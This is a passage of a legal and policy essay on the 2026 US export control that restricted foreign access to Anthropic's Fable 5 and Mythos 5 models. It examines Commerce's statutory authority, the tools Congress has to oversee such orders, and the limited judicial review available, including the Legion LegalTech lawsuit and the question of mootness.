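A rule that the Harvard essay does not discuss gives Commerce a better textual argument. Since December 2024, the EAR have required the same authorization for a key that lets someone use software as for the software itself. If Fable 5 is software that needs an export license, then a foreign customer's login could count as a key to it. Wiley's account of the cloud opinions gives this reading some support, because the old exception applied only if the foreign user received no software license key.

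People usually log in to online software, so if every login were a key, the 2014 opinion would have protected almost nobody. The rule makes more sense for keys that activate or renew a copy of a program already on the customer's own machine. A court could still accept the government's reading, because the rule contains no wording about where the software runs.

#### Distillation

A competitor can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. Commerce could therefore argue that giving someone access to a model slowly releases its underlying technology. The Harvard essay responds by again comparing access to object code. An expert can work backward from object code to something like the source code, yet BIS does not treat handing over object code as a deemed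 export.

That answer is weaker than it looks, because the exclusion does not apply to object code sent abroad. A better objection is that distillation copies what a model does without transferring its weights, so the new model is a different item. Distillation also takes many queries, so the risk would support limiting volume or suspending suspicious accounts, but not a ban that applies from a customer's first query. And the government's public case in June concerned a way around Fable's safeguards, not copying.

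### What the pending access bills imply

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items under its jurisdiction. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both infer from it that lawmakers believed BIS lacked this power. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that they still described remote access to chips as a gap in export controls. Moolenaar chairs the House committee on China, so he had good reason to know what powers the government already had.

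The inference has limits, because the Supreme Court has long treated bills that did not become law as poor evidence of what an earlier Congress meant, and one chamber may vote to remove doubt about a power without conceding that BIS lacks it. The debate was also mainly about chips. A customer who rents a chip runs its own program, while a customer who uses a model receives information produced by the provider's system, so someone could consistently believe that BIS lacked power over rented chips but had it over some model answers.

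If the Remote Access Security Act became law, it would remove the strongest objection to the June letter. It would also make the next such letter easier to defend, unless Congress added standards for when officials may restrict access and for how long.

### Constitutional limits on delegation

Congress may give the executive wide discretion, but the nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide that discretion. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only in 1935. A year later, in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright*, it upheld a law that let the president ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which had been at war, and reasoned that Congress can delegate more freely in foreign affairs. In 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court kept the lenient "intelligible principle" test and upheld a telephone subsidy program. The ten paragraphs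 of policy in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) would almost certainly satisfy that test.

Challengers have a better chance if they argue that Congress never delegated the power at issue. In February 2026 the Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The president had relied on a power to "regulate" imports in an emergency. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the power to tax belongs to Congress, that IEEPA does not mention tariffs, and that no earlier president had used it to impose them. Roberts and two other justices also applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive claims a power of vast economic or political significance. The three liberal justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued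 in dissent that the doctrine does not apply in foreign affairs.

Much of this does not carry over to model controls. A license requirement is not a tax, and Congress expressly authorized both license requirements and individual notices in ECRA. The closest parallel is the word "export", which Commerce gave a new meaning that conflicted with its past advice. The consequences could also be large, because if answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, BIS could demand licenses for foreign use of a great deal of American online software.

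A court might still decline to call this a major question. The June letter covered two products of one company for 18 days, a small matter compared with tariffs on most of the country's trading partners. Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine in the tariff case. A challenger would do better to argue from the ordinary meaning of "export" and "release", because all six justices in the majority held the president to the ordinary meaning of a statute.

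### Writing a clearer mandate

A legislature could say in advance which models a control may cover. The leading current example is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill on "Federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier artificial intelligence". *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that its sponsors introduced it on July 23 and that it went to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Commerce could adjust the threshold by rule. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and report incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside auditors. Even if a company met all these duties, they would not by themselves stop officials from sending it another "is informed" letter.

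Training compute is easy to measure before release, but it is a rough guide to danger. In Anthropic's tests, its much smaller Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. A statute could instead name a capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software without expert help. That would track the danger more closely, but someone would have to test for it, and a new way of prompting the model could change the result. Congress could use compute to decide which models officials may examine, and tested capability to decide which ones they may restrict. Letting Commerce move the threshold keeps the law current, but it hands back to the department part of the decision that the threshold was supposed to settle.

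Requiring findings would make officials explain their decisions. ECRA already requires a detailed explanation for some decisions to allow exports. Before Commerce licenses certain exports to a country that supports terrorism, it and the State Department must give congressional committees 30 days' notice that describes the item's capabilities, explains why the export serves the national interest, and analyzes its effect on the region's military balance. ECRA does not require a similar explanation before officials block an export. For a hosted model, Congress could require findings on what the model can do, who tested it, whether foreigners can get the same help elsewhere, and why controlling the weights alone would not be enough. In an emergency, officials could act first and submit the findings, classified if necessary, within a few days.

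Requiring officials to use the least restrictive means would turn ECRA's "only to the extent necessary" into a usable rule. In June, officials could have exempted Anthropic's own foreign researchers from the start, as they did two weeks later for Mythos 5, or limited the order to the countries in the military-intelligence rule. Anthropic would still have had to identify users in those countries, and it might have shut everyone out anyway. Officials also cannot compare every option on the first day of a scare. The requirement would therefore work better as a condition for keeping a control than for imposing one.

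Time limits can apply to a single order or to the power to issue it. For single orders, BIS already has a temporary category on its control list, 0Y521, for items it has not finished classifying. An entry there lapses after a year unless BIS renews it, and Mayer Brown suggests using the category to publish a common standard for AI models. A 30-day limit would not have changed the outcome in June, because the order ended sooner. It would matter more for a control that officials had stopped defending but had not repealed, as happened with the Diffusion Rule. Section 4817 has only a weak version of such a limit. If an international export-control group has not adopted a proposed US control within three years, the responsible agency "may determine" whether to continue it alone, but the control continues if the agency does nothing.

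Congress can set an expiry date for the power itself. The No Technology for Terror Act of 2024, which extends export controls to certain foreign-made goods bound for Iran, ends seven years after its enactment. Unlike ECRA, earlier export laws also had expiry dates, but these did not reliably end the controls. When the Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed, presidents declared an emergency and kept its regulations in force under IEEPA, most recently from 2001 until Congress passed ECRA in 2018. An expiry clause for model controls would therefore also have to bar officials from continuing them under another statute.

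## How a legislature can check rules and individual orders

Congress can check an export control without rewriting ECRA. Existing law entitles it to advance notice of rule changes, access to export files and a quick vote against some regulations. It can also hold hearings and set the Commerce Department's budget. But Congress designed most of these tools for published rules that apply to everyone and stay in force for months. The June 12 letter went privately to one company, and the department withdrew the control after 18 days.

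### Advance notice of rule changes

Section 4821(c) of the U.S. Code requires the president to notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees in advance of "any proposed amendments" to the EAR and to explain the purpose of those amendments. Congress does not have to ask for the notice, which arrives while staff can still argue for changes.

The section sets no minimum notice period, so officials could comply by sending the notice the evening before a rule takes effect. The committees can object but cannot delay the rule, and Congress set no penalty for late or missing notice.

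Section 4821(c) leaves a larger gap because it covers only "amendments" to the regulations. An "is informed" letter does not amend them, so the section did not require anyone to tell Congress about the June letter. It also did not cover the May 2025 press release that ended enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule, because the rule stayed in the regulations. The formal repeal did amend the regulations, but by then officials had ignored the rule for about a year and a half.

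### Access to the government's files

Most export files are closed to the public. Under section 4820(h) of the U.S. Code, the department must withhold license applications, advisory opinions and evidence from investigations unless the secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. But a congressional committee with jurisdiction over export controls can see "any information obtained at any time" under ECRA or the EAR if its chairman or ranking minority member asks.

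The ranking minority member is a committee's senior member from the party that does not control the chamber. This member usually has little formal power, since the chairman schedules hearings and the majority controls subpoenas. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026, but two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren on the Banking Committee and Representative Gregory Meeks on Foreign Affairs, could still demand export records. They had jointly asked BIS for records on exports of semi-automatic firearms earlier that year.

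Members who receive confidential files may not disclose them unless the full committee decides that keeping them secret is contrary to the national interest. The majority controls that decision too, so a ranking member can learn that officials had weak evidence for a control but be unable to tell the public what was wrong with the evidence.

#### Senator Warren's request

Warren used this power in July 2026 to make a request about chips, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). The Foundry Due Diligence Rule requires contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC to presume that advanced chips need an export license unless the manufacturer has vetted the customer. The rule creates no license requirement of its own and relied on the worldwide requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. Warren argued that when officials stopped enforcing the Diffusion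 Rule, they reopened the route that the Chinese company Huawei had used to order potentially millions of chips through a front company.

In the letter, dated July 17 and posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she asked for every "is informed" letter and advisory opinion on the subject since May 13, 2025, along with license data and the chipmakers' quarterly reports. She also asked for all drafts of a guidance document that BIS had posted under a file name referring to the foundry rule and then quietly renamed. She gave the bureau until August 7 to respond.

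If a ranking member can demand "is informed" letters about chips, that member should be able to demand letters about models too. Warren has a good answer if the department objects that it writes these letters itself and does not "obtain" them. The statute's list of information "submitted or obtained" includes license determinations and replies to requests for advisory opinions, which officials also write. Another paragraph says that nothing in the section authorizes withholding information from Congress. Her claim to internal drafts is weaker, because the list includes nothing like them.

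For the June order, a ranking member could probably have obtained Lutnick's letter and whatever Anthropic had submitted in response. The records that would show whether the model was dangerous, the Amazon researchers' findings and CAISI's test results, would have been harder to get. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings straight to the administration, and CAISI tests models under arrangements separate from export licensing, so the department could say that it had not obtained either "under" export law.

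The statute sets no deadline for the department to respond and no penalty for refusing. It is also unsettled whether a court would enforce a ranking member's demand, since individual legislators have often failed to show the personal injury that a lawsuit requires. The department may answer in confidence, so the lack of a public response does not show whether it complied with Warren's request.

Her question about the foundry rule remained publicly unresolved. On August 10, three days after her deadline, the House Select Committee on China announced that its Republican chairman had recently asked BIS to make clear that the rule was still in effect (*Moolenaar*, 2026). He also thanked the bureau for its other work on chip controls, so the concern would be hard to dismiss as a partisan attack.

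### Letters from members

Any member of Congress can write to an agency at any time. On June 18, six days after the Anthropic order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions. Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu signed the letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They described the order based on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts, and first asked which laws the department had used.

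They then asked whether the department had followed the process for identifying emerging technologies, and what facts showed an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. They asked which technical evaluations officials had relied on and who had conducted them. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested all of them against the same standard.

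The members asked when the government first raised its concern with the developer, whether it asked for a voluntary pause, and whether it gave the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what criteria officials would use to lift the requirement or grant a license, how long this would take, and who would decide. Last, they asked whether other developers had received or would receive such letters, and whether the department would write a general rule.

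With honest answers to these questions, Congress could have judged whether the control was lawful and useful, and whether it treated one company differently from its competitors. But the department had no legal duty to reply. The four members wrote as individuals and did not invoke section 4820(h). A chairman or ranking member of the right committee could have demanded the underlying records, though that power covers only information the government holds and does not require officials to explain themselves.

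The members asked for a response by June 26, the day Lutnick partly lifted the control. At the July hearing, Kessler gave at least partial public answers on three of the subjects they had raised, but did not provide the technical analysis they requested.

### Hearings and budgets

At a hearing, members can press a witness who avoids a question, which they cannot do in a letter. But the chairman decides whether and when to hold a hearing, and other business takes up some of the time. Kessler's hearing was officially titled "FY27 BIS Budget: the AI Arms Race and the ICTS Office", according to Torres Trade Law. ICTS (information and communications technology and services) is another BIS program. Members of both parties also questioned him about advanced chips reaching China and about a blacklist of foreign companies that had not changed in eight months, according to Legis1.

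Members can request documents about matters a witness avoids in public. In her letter three days after the hearing, Warren pointed out that Kessler had failed to confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide license requirement for chips. For controls on a model, members could also hold a closed briefing, where officials could describe a jailbreak without publishing it. The June 18 letter offered a "classified roundtable" for this purpose. A closed session can take place within days, but it leaves the public with nothing to examine.

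Congress also has influence through the budget. Kessler was asking for $450 million for fiscal 2027 and more than 300 additional enforcement positions, which gave him a reason to cooperate. Congress could also bar BIS from spending money to enforce a license requirement on a hosted model until the committees receive the reasons for the requirement.

Cutting the budget would do little to restrain the use of private letters, because a letter costs almost nothing to send. The cuts would fall on staff who investigate chip smuggling, which both parties want to stop. A spending condition is more precise, but both chambers have to pass it and the president has to sign it, and it normally lasts one fiscal year. It could influence the next order but would come too late to affect one that officials had already issued.

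### The Congressional Review Act

Congress passed the Congressional Review Act (CRA) in 1996 to make it easier to cancel agency rules. An agency must send each new rule to both chambers and to GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to pass a resolution of disapproval. In the Senate, 30 members can force a resolution out of committee, opponents cannot filibuster it, and a simple majority passes it. The House has no equivalent procedures. If the resolution becomes law, the rule loses all effect, and the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form", as the law firm Pillsbury notes.

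The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how US agencies make decisions. ECRA's list of exemptions does not mention the Congressional Review Act (CRA), so Congress can use the CRA against an export rule even when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not have to take public comment.

#### The decision on the AI Diffusion Rule

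The procedure depends on the agency admitting that it has made a rule. When Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it did not send the announcement to Congress. Warren asked GAO that November whether Commerce should have done so. GAO concluded on May 12, 2026, that the announcement was itself a rule.

The CRA borrows the APA's definition of a rule, which is an agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. GAO found that the press release met this definition because it came from Commerce, applied to every company under the regulations, and described how the department would act from then on.

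Commerce replied that the press release was only the first step toward a repeal and therefore not a final action. GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not final, because the department had not begun the steps needed to carry it out. But the instruction to enforcement staff was already complete, and officials had not asked for comments on it or presented it as a draft. Commerce also relied on a court test for when an agency's action is final enough to challenge, but GAO answered that the test governs private lawsuits, not Congress's power to review rules.

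The department's other defense was that agencies may choose which violations to pursue. GAO accepts this when the underlying duty remains in force. In 2024 it had found that the CRA did not apply to a 12-month Education Department policy sparing student borrowers some penalties for missed payments, because the payments remained due and interest continued to build up. In January 2026 it had applied the CRA to a press statement that released some credit unions from reporting their income from overdraft fees. GAO treated the Diffusion Rule announcement like the credit union statement, because Commerce was acting as though the license requirements no longer existed. Commerce had weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

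Under this reasoning, an administration cannot avoid review by making policy in a press release. The reasoning should also apply to a general announcement that imposes a control, such as a statement that every developer of advanced models now needs a license for foreign users.

The practical result was much weaker. GAO took almost six months to answer Warren and issued its decision one day short of a year after the press release. GAO could not compel Commerce to submit anything. Pillsbury reported afterward that BIS had not sent the announcement to Congress or said whether it would. Companies that ignored the rule still ran a legal risk, because the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA.

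Congress could still have acted without the department's cooperation. Warren had GAO's decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18. Under Senate practice, this can start the period for acting on a resolution to cancel a rule that an agency failed to submit. But a resolution canceling the non-enforcement policy would have gone for signature to the president whose administration had adopted the policy.

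#### Why an order to one company probably escapes

Unlike the APA's definition of a rule, the CRA's excludes statements of "particular applicability", and this exception matters a great deal for AI models. GAO describes a rule of particular applicability as one that is addressed to an identified entity and governs what that entity may do, given its specific circumstances. The June 12 letter closely matches this description. Lutnick addressed it to Anthropic, named two of its models, and acted after researchers had found a weakness in one of them.

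GAO's test depends on whom the agency addressed and whose conduct it regulated, and the letter's license requirement applied to Anthropic. Someone who wanted Congress to review the letter could argue that it also affected every foreign user and many Americans. But those customers lost access as a consequence of the requirement on Anthropic, as any company's customers might if the government refused the company a license.

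A legislature would do better to target any general standard behind the individual letters. GAO's decision cites an earlier dispute in which Commerce argued that a notice inviting grant applications was not final, because officials made the real decisions when they judged each application. GAO held that the notice was a rule because it set the process and criteria for all applicants. By the same logic, a document that sets out how officials will decide which models to restrict could be a rule even if each restriction is not.

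The unpublished framework from August might be such a document. The administration calls it voluntary, but GAO has treated letters from the Federal Reserve as rules because they set expectations that shaped how banks operated. A harder problem is that the CRA applies to agencies and not to the president, so the answer could depend on whether the White House or a department adopted the framework. Any member of Congress could ask GAO, which would need the text to answer.

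### Review modeled on arms sales

The administration must notify Congress before it approves a large arms sale, and members then have a fixed period to try to block it. In December 2025, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed a similar process for advanced AI chips in the AI OVERWATCH Act. At the time, the administration was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

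Under Mast's bill, Commerce would send each proposed license to Congress, which would have 30 days to block it through a joint resolution of disapproval. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes this as the process Congress has used to oversee arms sales since 1976. The bill would apply to exports to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government of Venezuela, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*.

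The Senate took up a different version in April 2026, sponsored by Republican Jim Banks and Warren. FDD Action's summary, *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), describes a ban on selling the most capable chips to adversaries. Commerce would have to make certain certifications and give Congress 30 days' notice before approving a license for other advanced chips. The summary does not mention a disapproval vote.

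Supporters of the OVERWATCH Act tried to pass it as part of the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as essential. In July, Senate Republicans agreed to include it in a large package of amendments. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that the defense bill was stuck until after the November elections and that industry groups were lobbying hard against several of the chip measures. The defense bill is not a reliable route. An earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, passed the Senate but was dropped from the final bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare.

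The measure remained in the defense bill text of December 8. According to Banks's announcement, published by the Indiana radio station WBIW as *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), it extends the ban on selling the most advanced chips to "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Before Commerce licenses less advanced AI chips, it must certify to Congress that the exports will not reduce US supply, violate existing controls or give unauthorized users remote access. It must also license each export individually. Banks's list of provisions does not include a vote to block a license. Members can later challenge what Commerce certified, but Commerce decides whether to issue the license.

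Neither version would have covered the June letter. Both concern chips, and both check officials who may approve exports too readily, whereas the complaint in June was that officials had restricted a model too readily. Holding a restriction for 30 days of review, as the bills do with a chip sale, would not work either. The chips stay with the seller during the review, but foreigners could keep using a dangerous model or copy its weights while the restriction waited. A version for models would have to let the restriction begin at once and let Congress vote while it was in force.

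### The vote arithmetic

Congress could once cancel executive decisions more easily, because many statutes let one or both chambers do so by a vote, without the president. The Supreme Court struck down this practice in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The House then voted to cancel the suspension under a law that let either chamber do so. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

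Justice Byron White argued in dissent that legislative vetoes had let Congress delegate broad powers while keeping some control over their use. Export controls illustrate his concern, because Congress still delegates broad power over them but can no longer use a simple veto to check how that power is used.

A disapproval resolution now needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. An override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if all of them vote. A president who wants to keep a control therefore needs the support of only 146 representatives or 34 senators. Commerce acts for the president, who can be expected to veto the resolution unless a previous administration issued the control. Nearly all successful resolutions under the Congressional Review Act have canceled rules from a previous administration.

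Arms sales show how hard it is for a legislature to block an executive decision, even when majorities in both chambers agree. In 1986 both chambers voted to block a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia, and President Reagan vetoed the resolution. He removed the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the sale to win over senators, and the override fell one vote short, 66 to 34. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate did not override him. The 1986 case is more encouraging because opponents got the Stingers removed even though they lost the override vote.

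If a control instead lapses unless Congress renews it, its supporters, rather than its opponents, must pass a bill. They need only ordinary majorities, because a president who wants the control will sign the renewal.

| Procedure | Result if Congress does not act | Votes needed for a different result, if all members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval, with the president's agreement | The control continues | 218 in the House and 51 in the Senate |
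| Disapproval, over a veto | The control continues | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate |
| Expiry unless Congress renews | The control ends | 218 in the House and 51 in the Senate |

The last row leaves out the filibuster. Opponents can normally hold up a Senate bill unless 60 members vote to end debate, so 41 senators could block a renewal and let a useful control expire. Congress could avoid this by giving renewals the same protection from delay that disapproval resolutions have under the CRA.

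Some controls should not depend on a vote. Congress cannot debate every license requirement BIS imposes, and members who had to renew hundreds of them would soon approve them in bulk. Votes are better suited to new controls on widely used models, because these controls are rare, affect many people and rest on facts that can change within weeks.

### An order that lasted 18 days

The June order moved so quickly that oversight tools that work tolerably well on a standing rule would have failed. The table counts from June 12, using actual dates where Congress acted and the normal timing of each procedure where it did not.

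| Instrument | Timing | Obstacle in June |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Before a rule takes effect | The letter amended no regulation |
| Demand for files by a chairman or ranking member | Possible from day 1 | Officials face no deadline |
| Questions from members | Sent on day 6, with answers due on day 14 | Officials need not answer |
| Public hearing | Held on day 32 | The control had ended |
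| GAO decision under the CRA | About day 180, at the pace of the Diffusion Rule case | The Act probably excludes an order to one company |
| Arms-sale review | Up to day 30 | Proposed only for approvals of chip exports |

The demand for files was the only formal power that could have produced evidence in time. If Warren or Meeks had invoked it on Monday, June 15, the department would have been legally required to hand over the letter while the control was still in force. The committee could not have lifted the control, but it could have read the legal basis and any stated reasons, then asked officials, in a closed session if necessary, why they were blocking Fable 5 when foreigners could use Chinese models.

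Afterward, officials continued to clear individual customers for unreleased models until at least September 17, so Congress had the whole summer to look into the process. But the administration describes it as voluntary. If companies hand over their customer lists voluntarily, the department can argue that it did not obtain them under export law, and a ranking member's right to see the files may not apply. By making requests instead of issuing orders, officials can therefore deny Congress one of its best sources of information while keeping most of their influence over the companies.

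Congress could partly fix this by extending the advance notice duty in section 4821(c). Within two days of issuing an "is informed" letter that restricts an AI model, officials would have to send the two committees the letter and the technical assessment behind it. The same duty could cover any government request that a developer delay a release or limit its customers. Members would no longer have to ask, six days into a shutdown, which law the government had used. Telling more people the details of an unfixed weakness carries some risk of a leak, but the committees could receive the most sensitive parts in a secure room.

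## What courts can review

People who object to a federal agency's decision can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The judge then asks whether the agency followed the required procedure, stayed within its statute and gave reasons that fit the evidence. But under 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a), functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act "shall not be subject to" the APA's provisions on public comment, agency hearings and judicial review, with exceptions for some penalty cases.

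The exclusion dates from the start of the Cold War. *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979*, a 1990 study by Cordell, traces it in part to a belief behind the 1949 export law that presidents must act quickly abroad and that judges lack expertise in foreign policy. Congress kept the exclusion in 1979 and again in 2018, so nobody could ask a judge to decide under the APA whether the June letter was arbitrary, or whether Commerce had considered that foreigners could get the same help from a Chinese model.

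The EAR let anyone directly harmed by a BIS decision appeal within the department, but appeals go to the under secretary. In June that was Kessler, whose superior, Lutnick, had signed the letter.

The exclusion covers only the APA. A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, and a company charged with breaking a control can argue that the control did not apply to it.

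### Ultra vires review

When a judge hears an "ultra vires" claim (Latin for "beyond the powers"), the judge asks only whether an official plainly exceeded a legal power. Cordell describes the leading early export case, *Dart v. United States* (1988), in which the Commerce Department accused Dart of shipping machinery to Czechoslovakia without a license. An administrative law judge at the agency dismissed the charges, but an assistant secretary reversed the dismissal, fined Dart $150,000 and barred Dart from exporting for 15 years.

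The statute made the department's decision final and closed to judicial review. But it allowed the official only to "affirm, modify, or vacate" the ruling, and the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that this did not include reversing it.

The same court considered ECRA in *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), after BIS restricted exports to a Chinese textile company over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang. Judge Gregory Katsas described the question as whether ECRA lets Commerce restrict exports to foreign entities that violate human rights. The company lost because ECRA allows controls that serve foreign policy, which can include human rights. To win, it had to show that Commerce had violated a "specific prohibition in the statute that is clear and mandatory". *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) also applies this test to BIS.

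In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court kept ultra vires claims narrow. Texas and a landowner wanted to challenge a federal license to store nuclear waste in the state, but the statute on judicial review required challengers to have been parties to the licensing proceeding, and neither was. The Court would not let them bring an ultra vires claim instead. Justice Kavanaugh compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football, and said they are unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate way to get into court or has foreclosed every other kind of review. The government could argue that section 4821(a) forecloses every other kind of review, but the section lists parts of the APA and mentions no other kind of lawsuit.

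This test weakens some of the best arguments against the June letter. A judge who thinks that answering a foreigner's prompt is not an "export" on the best reading of ECRA could still have to leave the letter in place, because Congress did not expressly exclude hosted access. ECRA does prohibit controlling "informational materials," but it is hard to show that this prohibition clearly covers a working AI model.

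A challenger might do better with section 4817, which limits emerging-technology controls to technologies that agencies have already identified. If Commerce admitted that no agency had identified Fable 5, the case would resemble *Dart*, because an official would have acted outside the options Congress listed. Commerce could reply that a precondition is not a "specific prohibition", or rely instead on the military-intelligence rule. ECRA's ban on license fees is a much clearer limit, and Dong argues that the administration broke it by demanding a share of Nvidia's chip revenue from China.

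Even a successful ultra vires claim may achieve little. Cordell notes that the court sends the matter back to the agency, which can reach the same result by the correct procedure. Commerce could first have agencies identify the technology, then reissue the letter.

### Constitutional claims

In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a former CIA employee sued after the agency fired him because he was gay. A statute let the CIA director dismiss any employee whenever they thought it advisable. The Supreme Court held that judges could not review the director's judgment under the statute but could hear the employee's constitutional claims, because Congress must be clear if it wants to bar such claims. Section 4821(a) does not mention the Constitution, and Dong concludes that constitutional claims against BIS remain open.

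The most natural claim against a private letter is that it violated due process. The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to respond before it takes their liberty or property. In an emergency, the government may act first and hear them soon afterward. Anthropic said the June letter did not give specific details of the security concern, which would have made a response difficult.

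The harder step is to show what the government took. Cordell points out that the Constitution gives nobody a general right to trade internationally. Anthropic or a customer could instead have relied on their existing contracts. Most foreign users could not have made this argument, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. The hospital in Toronto would have needed Anthropic or an American customer to bring the case.

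### Defenses in penalty cases

A company accused of violating a control gets more protection. ECRA's exclusion has an exception for civil penalties, which Commerce can impose only after notice and a formal hearing. A criminal defendant gets a trial. In either proceeding, a developer could argue that it had not exported anything.

But the developer would have to disobey first, and few executives would risk the penalties to get a hearing. A willful violation of ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. A civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, and Commerce can also take away a company's right to export. A provider that kept a model online might face a separate charge for each foreign user.

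A defendant who reaches court may find a judge hostile to secret rules. In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), a federal appeals court reversed a man's conviction for trying to export riflescopes without a license. The State Department had decided privately that the scopes were military items, and prosecutors argued that the court could not review that decision. Judge Frank Easterbrook compared the tactic to those of totalitarian regimes. The government had also failed to prove that the defendant knew he needed a license. A company would lose that defense once it received an "is informed" letter, because the letter tells it that it needs a license.

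### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

The only reported lawsuit against the June order came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It used Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23.

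Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA, IEEPA and the APA. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement while the case continued. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not recover ground lost to competitors during a shutdown.

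The APA claim faced the exclusion in section 4821(a). The other claims would probably have had to meet the ultra vires test, unless Legion based a due process claim on its contract.

#### Standing

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant's action caused and that a ruling could fix. Legion's injury was easy to describe. Causation was less direct because Commerce had written to Anthropic, and the order did not forbid Legion's American staff to use the models.

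Legion still had a good answer. The order directly covered its Canadian developers, and Anthropic had cut off everyone else because it could not check nationality. Courts accept that the government has caused an injury if its order predictably led another company to inflict it. Anthropic also wanted to restore its product, so a ruling against the order would probably have helped Legion. Dong makes a similar argument for customers and competitors who want to challenge the government's conditions on chip sales.

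OpenAI's customers would have had a harder time suing over the limited release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI described the government's intervention as a request, so a judge might have concluded that the company chose to limit the release. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit over government pressure on social media companies, largely because the plaintiffs could not show that officials, rather than the platforms, had caused the removal of their posts.

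Anthropic had the clearest standing, but no report indicates that it challenged the June letter in court. When The Next Web asked about Legion's suit, the company pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership". Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, so fear of suing the government doesn't by itself explain why it held back. But it needed Commerce's cooperation to get the model back online, and it got that cooperation within three weeks.

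#### Mootness

The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court therefore never ruled on whether the order was legal.

If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that the case was moot, meaning that the judge no longer had a live dispute to decide. The D.C. Circuit dismissed an appeal on this ground in *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007). The State Department had adopted a policy of refusing export licenses to an arms maker, but ended it during the appeal. The company still wanted a ruling on whether the APA applied to such refusals. The court did not decide that question because it saw no reasonable expectation that the department would repeat its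 conduct.

Two exceptions to mootness might have helped Legion. Under the first, a defendant who voluntarily stops the challenged conduct must make clear that it is not reasonably likely to recur before a court will treat the case as moot. The Supreme Court applied this rule to the government in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Officials had removed a man from the No Fly List and said they would not put him back based on the information they then had. The Court unanimously held that this did not make the case moot.

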